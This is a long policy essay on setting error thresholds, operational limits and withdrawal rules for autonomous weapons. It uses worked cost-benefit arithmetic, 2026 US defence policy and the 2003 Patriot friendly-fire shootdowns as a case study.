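The risk of escalation is another reason to give the worst outcomes extra weight. Scharre describes an armed autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis, which could start the fighting by attacking a legitimate military target when its commanders didn't want to attack anything. A limit based on the death toll of the first strike would miss most of the resulting harm.

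A disaster can also damage an alliance. A country that loses one aircraft to an ally's mistake may accept an apology, but if it loses ten in a day, it may withdraw its remaining aircraft. Crews may also lose trust in a system after a notorious accident and switch it off, even if it was still saving more lives than it took.

### Counting each harm once

Most of these are ordinary harms that happen to be large, and they belong in the estimate of the loss. Suppose shooting down one allied jet is a loss of 20 units, and shooting down ten in a day also leads the ally to withdraw, which adds another 300. The total loss is 500 units, two and a half times the loss from ten separate incidents. If the owners include the 300 and then multiply the total because disasters are especially bad, they count the broken alliance twice.

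A small amount of extra weight can reverse a decision. If the battery makes confident errors on 1 friend in 1,000, those errors do 20 units of harm per 1,000 friends against a gain of about 29, so the battery is worth having. If the owners count each of those errors as 1.5 times as bad, the harm rises to 30 and they should refuse the battery. Refusing spares about 1.5 friendly jets per 1,000 but lets about 40 more attackers through. At the original harm ratio of 20, that leaves the force about nine units worse off. Owners who want the extra weight should be able to name the harm that the original ratio left out.

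Even irreversibility, perhaps the most common reason for caution, may need no special weight. Every death is irreversible, including those that system A causes one at a time. Some decisions are different because people can't undo them when they learn more, but plain expected value can account for that.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show how in a model of an economy deciding how fast to adopt a new technology. The planner in the model is risk-neutral and gives disasters no extra weight. There is a 20 percent chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. If it comes, half of the sectors using the technology will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the technology only when

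extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × lasting loss if stuck

The yearly chance of disaster starts at about 1 percent and falls as time passes without one, because the technology is then more likely to be harmless. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has dropped from 20 percent to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Waiting therefore has value even for someone who isn't especially afraid of disasters.

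In the paper's numerical example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. The better technology spreads more slowly because the model assumes damage grows with capability. When the damage is small compared with the output, faster growth speeds up adoption. Private firms in the model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

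The timescales depend heavily on assumed numbers, and Acemoglu and Lensman themselves urge caution. Their model also fits the battery poorly in one respect. They assume society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, but nobody learns about a battery's errors while it is in storage. They acknowledge that if early use teaches people about the risks, trying the technology in a few places first may make sense. A battery is also easy to switch off, unless the force has disbanded the crews who used to do its job.

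*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) uses a different model and finds that making developers liable for harm after it occurs often works better than restricting a technology in advance. Liability deters developers less when the damage would exceed what they could pay, which is most likely in the disasters that worry people.

### When the numbers are too uncertain to trust

Someone might accept this arithmetic but doubt that anyone can assign a probability to a war or a fleet-wide failure. The usual alternative is the precautionary principle, which in one strict form means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that US government agencies should use cost-benefit analysis instead. The paper concerns catastrophes that could kill tens of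 millions of people, but much of its reasoning also applies to smaller ones.

One of its examples is a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives, but with a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a serious problem that would harm millions. The strict rule requires the regulator to reject the drug, even though the expected number harmed is only 50 if the problem would harm 5 million people. The rule also gives no guidance when both choices could end in catastrophe, as when a missile defence might either limit a nuclear war or provoke one.

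An official who approves the battery without estimating the probability of a disaster is still acting as if it were low enough, just as an official who sets a threshold is acting on some cost ratio. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to state their estimates and improve them.

But the paper warns against relying on the numbers alone, partly because a bell curve can badly underestimate extreme losses. The largest monthly fall in the S&P 500 share index between 1871 and 2021 was 26.4 percent, while the worst expected from a bell curve with the same average and spread was about 15 percent.

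The opposite mistake, which philosophers call fanaticism, is to base the whole decision on a tiny, speculative probability because the imagined loss is so large. If a nuclear war would be a loss of a billion units, a one-in-a-million chance that the battery starts one outweighs its entire gain. Someone could claim that almost any weapon carries such a chance, and that going without the weapon does too. Phillips-Robins points out that a very large claimed effect can be a reason to distrust the estimate.

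The paper proposes requiring a convincing explanation in words alongside the calculation. Officials who cite the risk of war should be able to describe whose aircraft the battery might hit, how that country would probably respond and why nobody could correct the mistake in time. If they can't, the risk shouldn't decide the matter. This leaves room for judgment and bias, but it gives other people a specific claim to check.

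### When the victims gain nothing from the system

The pilots the battery might shoot down belong to the force it protects. They accepted some risk when they joined, and they may be safer overall because the battery stops attackers. Airline passengers flying overhead have accepted no such risk and may get nothing in return. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* notes the same problem with industrial plants, where one group may get the benefits and another the harm. Adding everyone's gains and losses together hides this uneven split.

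The law also treats the two groups differently. Armed forces may not target civilians, or launch attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Under the Pentagon definition that Scharre quotes, an "unintended engagement" includes civilian damage beyond what the law of war allows. A strike can therefore count as an error even if the system identified its target correctly. The law doesn't set an acceptable error rate for a classifier, so officials have to choose one.

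Abbas and colleagues would put such harm under a ceiling by default when it falls on people who did not accept the risk. They also want the loss to include damage to everyone affected. Otherwise, a system can look efficient because its victims are cheap to compensate or have no legal claim. The case for a ceiling is strongest here because a soldier might reasonably agree to a small risk from the battery in exchange for protection, but nobody has offered the passengers that exchange.

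The ceiling should apply to each group separately. Suppose airliners make up 2 percent of friendly contacts and all of the battery's confident errors involve them. An overall error rate of 1 in 10,000 then means a rate of 1 in 200 for airliners. Koessler and colleagues report that US oil and gas facilities already have to meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

However, a fixed ceiling can harm the people it is meant to protect. If human crews mistakenly attack civilians in 1 mission of 1,000, and a new system would do so in 1 of 5,000, a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 rules out the system and leaves the more dangerous crews in place. Koessler and colleagues suggest that when a technology adds to an existing danger, the limit should usually apply to the increase in risk. The new system would easily meet such a limit, provided that it replaces the crews' missions rather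 than adding more. Its owners should still have to show that they couldn't cheaply make it safer.

Who sets the ceiling also matters. IChemE says that in Britain elected representatives define the public attitude to major industrial hazards, in consultation with people who may benefit or be harmed. Civilians in a foreign war zone have no vote in the country that deploys the weapon, and its government rarely consults them. Abbas and colleagues argue that operators shouldn't set the limits alone, because looser limits make more systems look acceptable. They say operators should at least publish the limits with their reasons. An armed force might object that an enemy could exploit a published limit, for example by flying close to airliners. The force could still disclose the figure to a legislature or an independent reviewer with the power to reject it.

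## Approve with limits and fix the grounds for withdrawal

Owners who doubt a system can still approve it with limits. They can restrict where it works, let it answer "unknown", require a second sensor to agree, stop it after a few actions, or release it in stages. Each limit gives up some benefit to prevent some harm. If no combination of limits makes the system better than the alternative and keeps it below any ceiling on severe harm, the owners should refuse it.

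### Restricting place and conditions

Suppose trials show that the battery makes confident errors on 1 friend in 2,000 in normal conditions but on 1 in 100 when an enemy is jamming its radar, and that a tenth of all contacts appear during jamming. Overall, it makes 1.45 confident errors per 1,000 friends, which cancels its entire gain of about 29 units. If the crew switches it off during jamming, it loses a tenth of the gain, but the errors fall to 0.45 per 1,000 friends, and the battery is about 17 units better than never firing.

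This works only if the crew can tell when the restriction applies. If they miss a third of the jamming, the benefit drops from 17 units to 11. An enemy who learns about the rule can also switch the battery off by jamming it just before an attack.

Limits on where a system may operate are easier to follow. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) draws on experience leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close ground combat. But conditions can change. The battery did more harm than good in the quieter sector, and a busy sector can become quiet within a week.

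### Letting the system answer "unknown"

So far the battery has either fired at a contact or left it alone. With two thresholds, it could fire at contacts above the upper one, ignore those below the lower one, and pass the rest to the crew as "unknown". If the upper threshold stays at 3.27 and the lower one is 2.27, the crew receives about 48 of the 1,100 contacts, 37 of them hostile and 11 friendly. Suppose the crew, using radio calls and another unit's radar, stops half of the hostile contacts and shoots 1 in 50 of the friendly ones. The total gain rises from 29 units to 43, because the crew stops attackers that the battery would have let through.

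An "unknown" band doesn't catch confident errors, because they score too high to fall inside it. To catch those, the system would have to detect that a contact is unlike its training data even when the score is extreme. Shaya's proposed rule for radar images does this only for gaps in viewing angle, using the distance from the nearest angle in the library.

The label also protects friendly forces only if the people who receive it hold fire by default. The two jets that the USS Gettysburg fired at were already tagged "unknown". An enemy could also send cheap decoys to keep the crew busy with ambiguous contacts.

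### Requiring a second sensor

Suppose the battery makes confident errors on 1 friend in 500, too many to approve it on its own. Its owners add an infrared camera and let the battery fire only when both sensors indicate a hostile contact. The camera confirms 90 percent of hostiles and wrongly confirms 5 percent of friends, though the second figure would be higher if whatever caused the battery's error also affected the camera.

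| Arrangement | Hostiles stopped | Friends shot | Gain over never firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery alone | 39.5 | 2.5 | −11 |
| With camera, errors independent | 35.6 | 0.1 | 33 |
| With camera, a quarter of confident errors fool both | 35.6 | 0.6 | 24 |
| With camera, all confident errors fool both | 35.6 | 2.0 | −5 |

Adding the camera lets about four more attackers through, but it makes the battery worth having when the owners should otherwise have refused it. Using both sensors is better than never firing until about 87 percent of the confident errors fool both. The owners should therefore look for a second sensor that fails for different reasons than the first, even if it is less accurate. The main drawbacks are that a second reading takes time and that an attacker only has to defeat one of the two sensors.

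Agreement between sources can be misleading when they influence one another. In August 2009, Ramos's platoon was 20 hours into a firefight when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The intercepts may have led the observers to expect an enemy, in which case the three reports were much weaker evidence than three independent ones.

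### Capping actions before a human check

A cap lets the system act a fixed number of times before it has to stop and wait for a person to check what it hit. This limits the damage when one fault causes many errors. Suppose a wrong entry in the signature library makes every jet of one type look hostile, and eight of them fly home together. Without a cap, the battery could shoot down all eight, for a loss of 160 units, while a cap of two limits the loss to 40. If press reports are right that a single Kuwaiti fighter brought down three American F-15Es in March 2026, a check after the first shot might have saved the other two.

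A cap can't prevent the first error, and it does little to stop errors that happen weeks apart. It is most dangerous in a mass attack. If 12 missiles arrive together and each check takes 30 seconds, a battery with a cap of two may let most of them through.

A separate cap for each battery is also not enough, because 100 batteries with the same fault could each shoot down two jets. The count has to cover the whole fleet, which requires someone with authority over every battery. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a guide for Australia's industry department, similarly say that the controls available to an organisation using software agents depend on whether it governs every agent involved, shares rules with other organisations, or operates in the open with no common authority. An army can impose a cap on its own batteries, but it would have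 to negotiate one that also covered its allies' batteries.

### Releasing in stages

Suppose a force has bought 100 batteries, and each would meet 1,000 friends and 100 hostiles a month. It first runs two for a month in shadow mode, in which they label contacts but can't fire. If the true rate of confident errors is 1 in 200, investigators should find about ten errors, none of them fatal. If the force had put the other 98 straight into service, they would have done about 7,000 units of net harm that month.

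If the batteries make no confident errors, the trial gives up about 2,800 units by keeping 98 of them in storage for a month, which is as bad as letting 2,800 attackers through. If the only possibilities are no confident errors and the bad rate, and a month of shadow running would show which is true, skipping the trial makes sense only when the chance of the bad rate is below about 29 percent.

Staging fails when a later stage includes conditions that earlier ones didn't, as when Waymo's cars encountered a closed freeway lane. The earlier evidence also loses value if engineers change the software between stages.

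### Writing the withdrawal rule

Suppose officials approve a system expecting one catastrophic error per 10,000 uses, and it then makes two in its first 2,000. At the expected rate, 2,000 uses would produce 0.2 errors on average. If errors are independent, the chance of none is e^(−0.2), or 81.9 percent, and the chance of exactly one is 0.2 × e^(−0.2), or 16.4 percent. The chance of two or more is therefore less than 2 percent.

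One error in 2,000 uses would be much weaker evidence, since at least one happens by chance 18 percent of the time. A withdrawal rule can therefore set a different limit for each error. A system at the approved rate would reach any given limit in this table by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

| Catastrophic error | Suspend the system if it happens within |
|---|---|
| First | 500 uses |
| Second | 3,500 uses |
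| Third | 8,100 uses |
| Fourth | 13,600 uses |

A system at exactly the approved rate has about a 13 percent chance of reaching at least one of the four limits, because each limit adds a chance of a false alarm. Owners who find that too high can raise the limits, but then a bad system will stay in service longer.

The figure of less than 2 percent is not the chance that the system is as safe as promised. Suppose the owners began with odds of ten to one that the true error rate was 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. Two errors in 2,000 uses are about 16.5 times as likely at the higher rate, so the owners should now think there is about a 62 percent chance that the true rate is ten times the one they approved.

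A rule that counts only disasters can't take effect until disasters have happened. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, there is an 86 percent chance that the second error comes within 3,500 uses, but by then the system has hit two friendly aircraft. It is better to also count near misses, such as missiles that miss a friendly jet and wrong labels that the crew overrules. If the crew stops nine wrong labels out of ten, counting every wrong label gives ten times as much evidence, and the owners can suspend the system before anyone dies. They need a separate limit for wrong labels because the approved rate covers only disasters.

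The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent. If one fault brings down two jets in the same minute, that counts as one incident in 2,000 uses, which chance could easily explain. But it shows that the fault can affect several aircraft at once, so the rule should set a limit on the size of an incident as well as on the number of incidents.

### Why the rule has to come first

Suppose the system completes 20,000 uses without an error, then makes two in the next 2,000. Its critics will point to the last 2,000 uses, over which a system at the approved rate would make two or more errors less than 2 percent of the time. Its defenders will count all 22,000 uses, which raises that probability to about 65 percent.

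The critics are overstating their case, because they picked the window after seeing the errors. Over 22,000 uses, a system at the approved error rate has about a 28 percent chance of making two errors within some stretch of 2,000 uses. But the defenders could be wrong too, especially if a recent update made the system worse. A rule written in advance would have set when the count starts, how long the window is and whether an update resets the count.

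Withdrawing a system also gets harder over time. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that weapons programmes gain political backers once procurement starts, and that forces come to depend on a system once they field it. The opposite can also happen. Public anger after one terrible accident could force officials to withdraw a system that was still saving lives. They could defend the system more easily if they had published a rule for withdrawal before the accident.

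### Who should be able to stop it

The crew should be able to stop their own battery at once, without asking permission. Suspending the whole fleet may leave other units exposed, so that decision should belong to a named official who isn't responsible for delivering the programme on time. Returning the system to service should require more evidence than suspending it. The force also has to keep something to fall back on. If it has disbanded the crews who used to do the job, withdrawal means no defence, and nobody will want to order it.

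Under current US policy, the manufacturer can't hold this power. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This rule is sound, because a company that could switch off the system could cripple a force in the middle of a war. But the manufacturer may be the first to find a fault that every copy shares, so contracts should require it to report such faults immediately to the official who can suspend the fleet.

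The memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this leaves accountability with the chain of command rather than external regulators. Commanders know best how a suspension would harm operations, but suspending a system may also require them to admit that approving it was a mistake.

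The Pentagon has a chance to decide who can suspend an autonomous weapon across the whole force. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a proposed new command, which could name that person.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to a March 2026 summary by the Congressional Research Service (2026). According to the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, the main requirements are that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that a weapon has demonstrated its performance and reliability under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*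 also calls for clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions.

These requirements are sensible, but they leave most of the decision open. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition. Some flexibility is useful, because an interceptor with four seconds to stop a missile can't follow the same procedure as a drone that patrols for hours. But without a numerical reliability threshold, two officials could read the same trial results and disagree about whether the weapon qualifies.

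Some weapons also need a review by senior officials. Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019 a spokesperson told the outlet that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no programme had met the criteria, or those that did had received waivers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever stopped one.

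The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could bring limits into line with new evidence, but they also give officials a regular opportunity to loosen a rule that a weapon has just broken. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, discussed the disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

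Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum to ask what would reduce the risk if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. According to a summary from his office, he also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous or AI-enabled systems.

Congress is also considering its own rules. The draft that Arms Control Today describes would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Both would help with a withdrawal rule, which needs a complete count of errors and enough data to find their causes. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records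 that Congress has already enacted a section on waiver notification.

### The 2026 strategy as a claim about costs

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a department-wide AI strategy. The Department of War (2026) instructs its staff to accept that the dangers of being too slow "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend.

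The sentence can be read as a claim that delay would cause more expected harm than the errors that more testing would have prevented. It can also be read more weakly, as saying that no system is perfectly aligned, so a force that waited for perfection would never field anything. The weaker claim is obviously true, but it doesn't help decide how much imperfection to accept.

This claim could be true of one system and false of another. The strategy covers chatbots for three million staff as well as swarms and software for "kill chain execution". A bad draft of a memo wastes a few minutes, so the claim is probably right for an office chatbot. For the 98 batteries in storage, whether it is right depends on whether the chance of the bad error rate is above or below 29 percent, and a general instruction can't settle that.

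To support the claim for a particular weapon, officials would need to show roughly how many losses it would have prevented during the months of delay, and how much harm its errors would have caused at the rate measured so far. The memo gives no figures for either. Officials would also need evidence that testing is what causes the delay. If the factory needs six months to build the batteries anyway, a three-month trial in the meantime adds almost no delay. They should also show that people could find and correct a fault soon after fielding, since the case for fielding early is stronger when errors can be reversed quickly.

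It wouldn't produce them either, because it orders metrics for deployment speed, usage and mission impact but none specifically for errors. It also tells staff to eliminate "blockers", and its list of them includes test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is one of the obstacles, although the wording could also mean removing obstacles to testing. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. On its face, that could include parts of Directive 3000.09, so Congress has good reason to put the most important limits into law.

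The strategy also calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 700 for each new version would take about 2,100 error-free trials, or 70 a day for a month. Running that many trials is easy with questions typed into a chatbot but very hard with aircraft. The requirement concerns general-purpose models rather than weapon classifiers, but a weapon that relied on one of these models could change with each new version.

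Another law, the defence act for fiscal 2026, may fill part of the gap. The Institute for Law & AI reports that it requires a standardised framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. If the framework includes error counts, the strategy's claim would become testable.

### Oversight and targeting speed in 2026

Limits need people to enforce them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's oversight of responsible AI. According to its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised positions at that time. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible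 AI were incomplete. The working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

Three people could not review 378 uses alone, but the military services and agencies carry out much of the work. GAO therefore also surveyed ten of these organisations about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. This matters because a withdrawal rule is useless if nobody monitors the system. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate for the department, and the survey doesn't show that any system failed.

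The oversight office's parent, the Chief Digital and AI Office, has also moved. It used to report to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. The January strategy put the same under secretary in charge of the Barrier Removal Board. One official can therefore weigh speed against safety, but nobody below the deputy secretary has the job of arguing for safety alone.

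Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If a team of 20 handled 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, as claimed for Project Maven, and one person reviewed each decision, reviewers working without breaks would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough time to check coordinates against a map, but probably not to find out that a building listed in old records has become a school.

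### The case for speed

The best argument for speed is that delay also kills people, and they are easy to overlook because they aren't named in any investigation. Attackers get through every month that a force lacks a good battery. The crews doing the job in the meantime also make confident errors, and they don't have to pass a trial with 2,100 clean contacts before they go on duty. Some faults appear only in the field, so a force that starts early, on a small scale, may have a safer system in two years than one that spends those years testing.

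Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, sets out the military advantages fairly. AI can sort through more sensor data than any staff could, and a side that decides faster can act before its enemy does. The group considers lost communications the strongest case for autonomy. An enemy will try to jam the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that needs approval for every shot is useless when the link fails.

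But nobody can call the drone back then. So the argument for speed is strongest for a defensive system on a ship in open water, where attackers arrive in seconds, few civilians are nearby and the crew can still switch the system off.

### The case for mandatory human judgment

The usual argument is that people understand things that machines don't. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A soldier infers intent from context, while a classifier compares pixels with learned patterns. This is plausible for ground combat today, but it is a claim about accuracy that better systems could overturn. Ramos's own story is about a human decision that went wrong, and Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions in the evidence might have changed the outcome.

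A stronger argument for keeping a person in the decision doesn't depend on people being more accurate than machines. People make mistakes for different reasons than machines do, so a human check is valuable when every copy of a machine shares the same faults. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that machine-learning systems can fail without warning in unfamiliar conditions and still produce confident outputs. A person can also be held responsible for the decision. Ramos immediately told a commander that the order to fire had been Ramos's own, and an institution can investigate, retrain or punish someone who accepts responsibility in this way.

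The requirement has to be mandatory because commanders under pressure will otherwise find a reason to skip it each time. The group proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The group also wants weapons to be certified, with their known failure modes listed, before the Pentagon awards a contract.

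Requiring five seconds of review would prevent the worst rubber-stamping, but experiments on human reviewers give little reason to think that is long enough to find an error the system presents confidently. A better law would also require a separate source of evidence and a test with planted errors.

The two arguments are strongest in different settings, so they conflict less than they seem to. A reasonable policy would make human judgment the rule in ground combat and wherever civilians are present, exempt close-in missile defence, and require a written record of every waiver. The hardest cases are in between, such as long-range drones over land with no reliable link. In those cases, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to remove the person, since they are the ones who can run the trials.

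### Civilian companies and insurers

Companies face a similar choice when they release AI models. Suppose a new model fails its developer's own alignment tests a month before its planned release. If the company holds the model back, it loses sales and a rival may get ahead, but it can still release a later version that passes.

A company that sets its own standards, runs the tests and makes the decision itself may relax those standards when money is short. If it finds the problem only after release, the decision is even harder because customers may already depend on the model.

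An insurer can act as an outside check because it loses money when a system it covers fails. It can ask for tests before offering cover, charge less when safeguards are good, and refuse to renew. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that this check is mostly missing for AI agents. Most of the risk falls under "silent coverage", where older policies for cyberattacks or professional liability may cover an AI failure without mentioning or pricing it. Insurers have begun to exclude AI failures from their policies, which leaves businesses to bear the losses.

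Rare, severe losses are the hardest to insure. Past claims are a poor guide because the technology changes quickly, so Trout and colleagues suggest using performance tests to set premiums. More than 80 percent of deployments rely on three model providers, and a fault in one could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. An insurer can't spread that risk across its policies as it does with unrelated fires, because the same fault affects all of those customers.

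For the largest disasters, the report proposes a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose money if the disaster happens) and government backstops. It also warns against insurers all withdrawing at once, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the loss of terrorism cover froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. In its worst case, a disaster that does about $100 billion in direct damage costs the economy several trillion dollars, partly because insurers suddenly stop offering cover.

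## A worked case: the Patriot missile system in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them and guides missiles to intercept them. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which caused coalition deaths or damage. The batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence "a substantial success" overall.

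The Patriot classified objects by criteria that people had programmed, not by machine learning. These included an object's flight profile and whether it answered an identification query. Its mistakes were easier to explain than a neural network's, because investigators could look up the criteria and see that they were too broad, whereas a neural network has no such list to check. But base rates, thresholds and human review work the same way for both kinds of program, and in both cases every copy can share a fault.

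### Two ways of firing

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the Patriot as an Army psychologist. The system needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s missile defence designed to meet a nuclear attack at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft.

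Hawley took part in studies before the Patriot entered service in 1984. They suggested that its automatic rules couldn't handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably enough to be used against aircraft. The Army at first instructed crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews needed it against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to control each step. The Army came out of the war with great confidence in the mode. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper, which a specialist on the Army's later investigation said "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in 2003.

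### The two shootdowns

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, explains that the computer's criteria were meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. The transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired at the aircraft.

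A person approved this shot, and Scharre reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode. But the crew had little information besides the computer's label. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

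Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which was supposed to give people time to check the target again. On 2 April, a false ballistic-missile track appeared. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, so its seeker locked on to a nearby F/A-18.

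Because of the safeguard, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. UPI (2003) reports that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last email home.

Lewis, who briefed the Board's inquiry, says instead that the system mistook the jet itself for a ballistic missile and recommended firing, and that the operator approved despite having information that it wasn't a missile. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command also found that the battery had mistaken the plane for a missile.

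The two accounts may be partly compatible. Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* shows how two similar radars tracking one aircraft can create a "ghost" missile track. If that happened here, a real jet produced the track of a missile that didn't exist. Scharre says Army investigators never established why the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

### Three error rates

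The Patriot's error rate in 2003 could be about 1 in 5 or 1 in a million, depending on the denominator.

| Friendly aircraft shot down | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 11 engagements | 18% | When a Patriot fires, how likely is the victim to be a friend? |
| 2 in 41,000 coalition sorties | about 1 in 20,000 | How likely is a flight to end with a Patriot shooting it down? |
| 2 in millions of possible observations | roughly 1 in a million | How often does a battery shoot down a friendly aircraft that it could observe? |

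Army investigators called the 18 percent "unacceptable", according to Scharre. That share matters to a crew about to fire, but it falls when the enemy attacks more often, as does friendly fire's share of casualties. With only eleven engagements, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 percent.

The second rate is the relevant one for a pilot. A pilot who flew one mission a day for 30 days would have had about a 1-in-700 chance of being shot down by a Patriot. This is an average over all coalition flights, including any that never came near a battery, so the risk was higher for flights near one.

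The third rate is the best measure of the classifier, but its denominator is a guess. The Board said only that possible observations were "in the millions". If every flight passed each of the 60 batteries the Board counted once, 41,000 sorties would give about 2.5 million observations.

The number of errors is uncertain too. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how software contributes to military accidents, counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent. One of the three is the F-16, which the Patriot locked onto with its radar but didn't fire at. Counting the lock makes sense if an error is a wrong decision to target, but then the system's many other misidentifications should count too. Robert Riggs, a reporter embedded with a battery, described repeated false alarms in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004). Some of the "missiles" didn't exist and others were US aircraft.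 The crews evidently didn't fire at most of them.

### What testing had already shown

No practical trial could have shown in advance that the Patriot would shoot down fewer than 1 friendly flight in 20,000. The trial would have needed about 60,000 flights without an error, by the rule of three, which is roughly one and a half times as many as were flown in the whole war.

Even without a precise rate, the Army had reason to know that something was wrong. The Board found that the main encrypted identification system, Mode 4, "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. *Machine Failing* cites Scharre's finding that operational tests had shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the problem nor covered it in operator training. Patriot batteries had also repeatedly "fired"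 on friendly aircraft in exercises.

These warnings were more useful than the overall error rate because they described the conditions for a disaster. When an aircraft's transponder fails while it is descending towards a battery, the chance of a false alarm is far higher than 1 in 20,000.

### A threshold for the wrong war

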